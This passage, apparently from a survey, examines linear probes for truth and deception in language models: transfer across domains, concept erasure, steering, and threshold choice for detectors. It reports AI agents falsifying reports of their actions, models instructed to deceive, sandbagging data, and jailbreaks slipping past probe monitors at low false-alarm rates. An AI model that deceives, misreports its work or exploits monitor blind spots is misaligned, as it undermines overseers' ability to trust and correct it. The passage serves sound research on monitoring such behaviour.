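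The experiments with mixtures are more convincing. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. Its AUROC was well below what a probe trained on the seventh task achieved. A more flexible classifier, which could choose among 16 small neural networks depending on the input, did no better than the linear probe.

They also took the six probes' directions $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_6$ and used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum,

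$$\theta_\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i.$$

If each probe were a shared truth direction plus some quirks of its own dataset, a weighted sum of the six probes could cancel many of the quirks and keep the shared part. Even with weights fitted to the seventh task's labels, the best sum did worse than an unconstrained probe trained on that task. This suggests that the six probes had too little in common with the seventh task.

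Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models probably have several "geometries of truth" that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

### The reply from joint training

Ying and colleagues argue that failed transfer doesn't imply separate representations. Their probes for ordinary truth failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, but a probe trained on all their datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So one direction works for all the domains, even though training on a single domain didn't find it.

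The jointly trained probe shows that a single direction can work across such different domains. It doesn't show that the domains share a representation, because joint training can also build such a direction by combining unrelated features.

Suppose there are $K$ domains, and each has its own truth direction at right angles to the others. Within its own domain, each direction separates true from false by $g$ standard deviations, and in the other domains it contributes only noise. Now add the $K$ directions together. In every domain, the sum has a gap of $g$ from the one relevant direction and noise from all $K$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

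$$s=\frac{g}{\sqrt K}.$$

With nine domains and a gap of 6, the ratio is 2, and the sum of the nine separate probes has an AUROC of 0.92 in every domain. Yet the domains have nothing in common. Each separate probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other eight domains, and the sum has an AUROC of 0.5 on a tenth.

Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. Their probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes, and adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well. They take this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, but adding probes that mostly agree would also work, so the result fits both views. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones".

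It is also unclear what a joint direction represents. In the simplified picture of the expectation-inverted set, a probe's score is $aT+bE$ for truth $T$ and expectation $E$. The probe ranks both ordinary and inverted statements correctly only if $b>|a|$, so it must give more weight to expectation than to truth. On these two kinds of data, the "general truth direction" may be closer to a direction for doing what the user asked.

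### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues propose that a model contains truthfulness directions of every degree of generality, from fully general to domain-specific. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an ordinary probe would blend general and specific directions, so it could transfer well to some domains and badly to others.

They test this by erasing directions from the activations. Their first method, Stratified INLP, builds on a technique from 2020 called iterative nullspace projection. It works as follows:

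1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its direction to a unit vector $v$.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing $h$ with $h-(v^\top h)\,v$.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. This gives several general directions at right angles to one another.
4. Do the same with smaller groups of domains, such as the factual ones, to remove the directions that only those domains share.
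5. Train probes on each domain separately, using what is left, and test them on every domain.

The first general direction had accuracies ranging from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also did well everywhere. After all the removals, most of the probes from the last step were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others. (Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code for the number of removals. The main text gives 5 directions for all domains and 9 for smaller groups, while the appendix gives totals of 21 and 22.)

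The second method is LEACE, a form of concept erasure from 2023. For a concept with two classes, it replaces each activation with

$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\delta$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the total covariance. The fraction measures how far the activation lies along the Fisher direction, and the formula subtracts that amount of $\delta$. The two class means then coincide, so a linear probe fitted to the erased data can do no better than a constant score. Among the changes that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest on average.

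Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time, then retrained and retested the probes for all domains. AUROC on the erased type fell to about 0.5. Probes for the other domains still classified their own data perfectly, but they now transferred well to some of the remaining domains and failed completely on others. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased type and the training domain.

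Overlapping sets of truth directions account for this pattern. Erasing the direction for one type did not damage every domain, which counts against the model having only one truth direction. But it did change transfer among the other domains, which counts against each domain having a completely separate direction.

The evidence for directions specific to one domain is weaker, because the method doesn't distinguish a special kind of truth from a quirk of the dataset. Once Stratified INLP has removed what the domains share, anything that still predicts the labels in one domain counts as specific to that domain. For example, a cue in the multiple-choice format of the sandbagging set would count, and so would a representation of deliberate underperformance. Text-only baselines for each domain would help separate the two.

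Ying and colleagues also fitted a model that assigns a "capacity" to each possible group of domains. Most of the capacity went to groups of three to six domains, which they take as mathematical support for the hypothesis. The model assumes that AUROC above chance adds up over the directions two domains share, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added domain. The fit is better read as a summary of the transfer results than as a separate test of the hypothesis.

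### Whether joint training reaches a new domain

A joint probe provides much stronger evidence of a shared representation if it works on a domain left out of training. Results are mixed. Azizian and colleagues found large losses on the held-out task, while Liu and colleagues found a loss of one to ten percentage points, depending on the type of probe.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *The Confidence Manifold*. They used questions paired with provided correct and incorrect answers. The table shows mean AUROCs on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER (a set of factual claims), first for probes trained only on TruthfulQA and then for probes trained on three datasets other than the test set.

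| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Cho and colleagues describe the original failure as "one of orientation, not of absence". Each dataset has a readable signal, but a probe trained on TruthfulQA points in the wrong direction. Training on more datasets largely corrected the direction for data the probe had never seen, except in the GPT-2 models. Adding together unrelated directions wouldn't produce that improvement.

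There are two reasons for caution. First, the mixture may have helped because it contained a dataset similar to the test set. SciQ and CommonsenseQA both pair short questions with right or wrong options. In Llama-3.2-3B they gained 0.24 and 0.23, and the mean in the table implies that FEVER gained nothing. In Mistral-7B, however, FEVER must have gained more than either. Second, the averages leave out HaluEval, which has an unusual format and would have been the hardest test of joint training. The TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

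In Jayabahu's original game, mixed training on ally and rival trials separated truth from the required answer, but the directions it found did not work in a closely related game. In this second version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers in the prompt. The original probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on it, while new probes trained on the second version reached 1.000 by layer 24.

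### Whether the two studies conflict

Azizian and colleagues and Ying and colleagues agree on most of the facts. Both found that probes transfer well among similar datasets and badly to some distant ones, and that a joint probe does well when its training data include the test domain. They reach different conclusions because Azizian and colleagues ask whether a probe transfers to a task it wasn't trained on, while Ying and colleagues ask whether any single direction fits all the known domains.

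They also study different labels. Poulis and colleagues distinguish research on whether statements given to the model are true from research on whether its own answers are correct, and place Azizian and colleagues in the second group. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so a correctness probe often has to rely on signs of uncertainty, which may well differ between biology and arithmetic. By contrast, most large models have learned that humans don't have 24 pairs of chromosomes, so a truth probe can use that information.

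Azizian and colleagues give good evidence that a correctness probe for one kind of question shouldn't be trusted on a very different kind. "Irreconcilable" is too strong, given how well their own joint probe did. Ying and colleagues show that poor transfer between pairs of datasets doesn't rule out a common direction, but they don't show that the model would use the same direction for a new kind of lie.

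Stacey and colleagues add a useful observation from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a simple linear model to the activations and measured the rank correlation between its predictions and the correctness of the answers:

| Training data | SciQ | TriviaQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Different task | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.09 |

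Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset still did well, so the activations still contained information about correctness. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations encode this information differently from one dataset to another.

The signal-to-noise ratio can fall in two ways. A smaller gap $w^\top\delta$ means the classes in the new data differ less along the probe's direction, as they would if the model represented correctness differently there. A larger spread $w^\top\Sigma w$ means something else in the new data, such as topic, varies along the probe's direction, in which case the concept's own direction could be unchanged. Researchers who have test labels can report both quantities alongside the AUROC, provided they use activations on the same scale.

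### Encoding and use

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

Ying and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong one $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

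$$\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q).$$

Adding a fixed multiple of a domain-specific truth direction at layer 15 raised the difference in log-probability between the correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's therefore rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%. When the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the changes in the difference were about +0.10 and −0.11. When it favoured the wrong answer, they were minimal, so steering didn't correct the model's mistakes.

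Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. Their experiment gives only limited support for this because all the questions were factual. This favoured the many specific directions that came from factual datasets, while the general direction also reflected sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A fair comparison would require steering with every direction on every domain, and with random directions of the same length.

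Other studies more directly support the idea that encoding a concept is different from using it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and decomposed a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to (fewer than one would be expected by chance).

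Removing sixteen features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of answers. Removing sixteen that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The features important only to the probe had the largest effect on the probe's score. The probe reads some features that the model uses, but many of the features most important to the probe have little influence on the answer. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest, since 86 of the 90 flips were from "true" to "false".

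Jayabahu compared two probes as steering directions in a Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals. On trials where the bit was 1, steering with the probe trained only on trials with allies moved the share of truthful answers between 0.16 and 0.93. The probe trained on trials with both allies and rivals detected the truth better, but steering with it moved the share only between 0.37 and 0.52.

Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along a correctness direction, and the error rate on held-out TruthfulQA questions ranged from 0.61 to 0.52 depending on the strength and sign. Steering along random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. This is evidence that the correctness direction influences the model's answers on TruthfulQA, the dataset the direction was derived from. Cho and colleagues also erased the direction, and AUROC fell to chance. AUROC measures only what a probe can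 read after the erasure, so this doesn't show that the model's answers depended on the direction.

### From a result to the next test

The table assumes a test set large enough for a narrow interval.

| Result | What it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC, but a text-only classifier or random directions do as well | Little about the concept | Use matched pairs that remove the cue |
| High AUROC, well above both baselines | A direction that these datasets share, for the concept or for something that coincides with it | Find examples where the concept and its closest rival disagree |
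| AUROC near 0.5, high ceiling | The training data didn't yield a direction that works here; one may still exist | Check other layers, then train on several domains and leave this one out |
| AUROC near 0.5, ceiling near 0.5 | No readable linear signal at this layer and these tokens | Check the labels, other tokens and other layers |
| AUROC well below 0.5, outside the range of random directions | A feature whose relation to the label reverses | Add training examples that separate the feature from the label |
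| Joint probe works only if training includes the test domain | One direction can fit the known domains, possibly as a sum of separate ones | Compare it with the sum of the separate probes |
| Joint probe works on a domain left out of training | A direction shared beyond the training domains | Leave out a whole family of similar datasets |
| Probe transfers, but steering along its direction has no more effect than random directions | Encoding, with no evidence of use | Remove the direction and measure the model's answers in each domain |

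## Choosing a threshold for use as a detector

Using a probe as a detector requires choosing a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request or alerts a reviewer. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that flag half of all harmless inputs. It doesn't show how many positives the probe catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate, or whether a threshold set on one dataset will work on another.

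### Detection at low false-alarm rates

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday computer tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that might lead them to misreport what they had done. They used a language model to judge whether each agent's report contained falsification, their term for a false claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts. They then replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained linear probes on its activations. They scored each trajectory (the full record of one run) by its highest-scoring token.

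On 37 positive and 295 negative trajectories from Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. For comparison, suppose that the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance. Inverting the earlier formula for the AUROC then gives a signal-to-noise ratio $s$ of 2.88. At a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the probe catches a share

$$\Phi\!\left(s-z_\alpha\right)$$

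of the positives, where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For a rate of 1%, $z_\alpha$ is 2.33, and the probe would catch $\Phi(0.55)$, or about 71%.

| False-alarm rate | Caught by the AgentDecept probe | Caught with normal scores and the same AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 71% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 100% | 89% |

The real probe did much worse than the normal curve at 1% and better at 5%. A few harmless turns apparently scored higher than most of the false reports, while nearly all the others scored lower than every false report. AUROC hardly registers those few turns, but they determine where a strict threshold has to go. (The sample is small. The 18.9% is seven trajectories out of 37, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 34%.)

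The two columns of results aren't quite comparable, because Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate on neutral turns, which are single steps of a run, but counted detections over whole runs. Runs averaged 16 turns. If alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one alarm in 15% of harmless runs.

If the AUROC compares whole trajectories, as the counts suggest, the actual share of harmless trajectories flagged must be much lower. Up to the point where the probe catches 18.9% of positive trajectories, the area above the ROC curve is at least 0.811 times that share. The total area above the curve is only 0.021, so the share is at most 2.6%. If scores were normally distributed, a probe that flagged 2.6% of harmless trajectories would catch about 82% of positive ones, so counting whole trajectories would make the shortfall larger.

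Setting the threshold on tokens instead of whole responses can change a headline result. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-implemented Apollo Research's deception probe and found that the released code set the threshold on individual tokens pooled across all responses, although the described method sets it on whole responses. Correcting the threshold reduced detection on the roleplaying set from 96% to 73.2% at a 1% false alarm rate.

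A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most attacks of a new kind. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts and tested them on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Across four models, the mean AUROC over the families was 0.88 to 0.95, but the probes caught only 19% to 42% of the attacks at a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

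One family of attacks adds a string of optimised text to a harmful request. On Mistral-7B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.968 for this family, yet it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 46.6% of them at a 5% rate. The prompts share one underlying request, which may be why their scores cluster and a slightly different threshold can catch many more of them. Another detector, on Llama-2-7B, caught 11.4% of this family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at a rate of 7.6%.

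A change to a probe can raise its AUROC while lowering its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on emails and tested them on text messages. With one to ten spam emails in the training data, using many more harmless emails instead of a balanced set raised the OOD AUROC by 0.012 on average, but lowered detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

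### Base rates

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is positive, and a probe catches 18.9% of the positives and falsely flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are positive, and the probe catches about 19 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 negative ones, so only about 2% of the conversations it flags are positive.

With $\pi$ for the share of positives, the share of correct alarms, called precision, is

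$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false-alarm rate. Even a probe that caught every positive would have a precision of only 9% here, because the false alarms would still outnumber the positives by ten to one. For half the alarms to be correct at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02%.

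On a balanced test set, the same probe would have a precision of 95%. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested on balanced sets, as many researchers do. Balancing the test set doesn't bias AUROC or the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, but the precision measured on it is a poor guide to precision where positives are rare.

One way to cope with false alarms is to send uncertain cases to a slower, more accurate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does this with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies cases that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large.

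### When the threshold stops working

As noted earlier, shifting every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can ruin a fixed threshold. The direction of the shift decides which errors the probe makes. In this invented example, the threshold is 5:

| Data | Honest | Deceptive | AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to set the threshold | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1.0 | No errors |
| New data, scores 5 higher | 6, 7, 8 | 12, 13, 14 | 1.0 | Flags every honest example |
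| New data, scores 5 lower | −4, −3, −2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | Misses every deceptive example |

Sadhu and colleagues found a similar result when they moved difference-of-means probes between 20 regulatory domains. Mean AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in the others, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs.

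Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on two collections of real users' prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. The last column shows detection after they reset the threshold using ToxicChat.

| Model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Attacks caught | Attacks caught, new threshold |
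|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The original detection rates looked good partly because the probes were raising two to five times as many false alarms as intended. Chance explains little of this, because with 200 prompts a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms could plausibly give up to about 9%, and all eight false-alarm rates are above that. The probes were also trained on other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, which probably lowered Dolly's scores. This can't fully explain the excess, since a baseline that measures only how unusual the text is, with no such training, had false-alarm rates of 12% to 17% on ToxicChat.

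Resetting a threshold requires harmless examples from the new setting but no new positives. If only one conversation in 1,000 is positive, a sample of ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, so the 99th percentile of its probe scores is a reasonable first threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. The sample has to be large for this estimate to be reliable, because only two prompts in a sample of 200 score above that point, compared with 50 in a sample of 5,000.

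Resetting the threshold on safe prompts from the new dataset also makes comparisons between probes fairer. Alpman and Altun set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. At those thresholds, difference-of-means probes transferred from one model to another flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. Probes trained on the target model flagged 27%, so the transfer wasn't the main cause of the false alarms. When they set the thresholds on other safe XSTest prompts, the false alarm rate fell to about 5%. The transferred difference-of-means probes then caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts and the transferred logistic regression probes caught 50.7%, although their AUROCs differed by less than 0.1.

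Changing the threshold can't fix a probe that ranks examples poorly. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on data like their training data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the original thresholds, only 1 to 22 of the 70 harmless requests went unflagged, depending on the probe. Choosing new thresholds from labelled matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%.

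### Long and multi-turn inputs in the Gemini study

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* studies how cyberattack probes behave when inputs in deployment are longer than those in training. The training data had no long prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages.

The researchers chose each threshold on validation data that differed from the test data, minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are and how costly it is to block ordinary users. The test results for three probes were:

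| | Linear, mean over tokens | Linear, highest moving average | Attention, highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, harmless multi-turn security chats | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |

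The mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks. The researchers made these attacks by adding a harmful request to large amounts of code. They made the long ordinary prompts in much the same way, and those averaged over 900,000 tokens. A 10,000-token request would make up about 1% of a prompt that long, so averaging would nearly erase its effect on the score.

Taking the highest moving average avoids this dilution, but every extra stretch of harmless text is another chance for a high score. This method caught almost all the long and multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security chats. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 61 of these chats. The attention probe in the last column, which isn't linear, was a better compromise. A different attention probe, trained directly on long prompts, cut the share of long attacks missed to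 1.3%, but it took 22 times the resources to train.

These are error rates at fixed thresholds, so they don't show whether the mean-pooled probe ranked long attacks badly or whether all long prompts scored low. In the second case, a separate threshold for long prompts could have caught many of the attacks. An AUROC computed on long prompts alone would distinguish the two.

### Calibration

Some systems treat a probe's output as a probability. The output is calibrated if, among examples given a probability of 0.8, about 80% are positive. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed share of positives, usually after grouping examples with similar predictions.

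Calibration can get worse while the ranking stays good. In the regulatory experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, the calibration error rose from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets left out of training. On the pooled data, the threshold with the best F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, was a probability of 0.01, far from the usual 0.5.

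A change in the base rate alone spoils calibration, but it is easy to correct if nothing else changes. Suppose a probe trained on balanced data gives a calibrated probability of 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. If one in 1,000 cases is positive when the probe is deployed, the corrected odds are 19 × 1/999, or about 0.019, which is a probability of just under 2%.

With calibrated probabilities, the threshold can be based on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss does harm $C_m$ and a false alarm does harm $C_f$, raising an alarm is worthwhile when the probability is above $C_f/(C_f+C_m)$. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, this threshold is about 1%, so an alarm is still worthwhile in the case from the previous paragraph.

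### What to report

A paper that proposes a probe as a detector should report at least the following:

1. The AUROC on each OOD dataset separately, since pooling can hide a good ranking or create a false one.
2. The detection rate on each dataset at a stated false-alarm rate, such as 1%, with the threshold set before the test. The paper should say which harmless data set the threshold, what false-alarm rate the probe actually had on the test data, and whether the rates count tokens, turns or whole conversations.
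3. The calibration error on each dataset, if anyone will read the scores as probabilities, along with the share of positives in the data.

The second item needs enough harmless test examples to measure the false-alarm rate. With 300 examples, a rate of 1% means three false alarms, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. With 10,000, the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.
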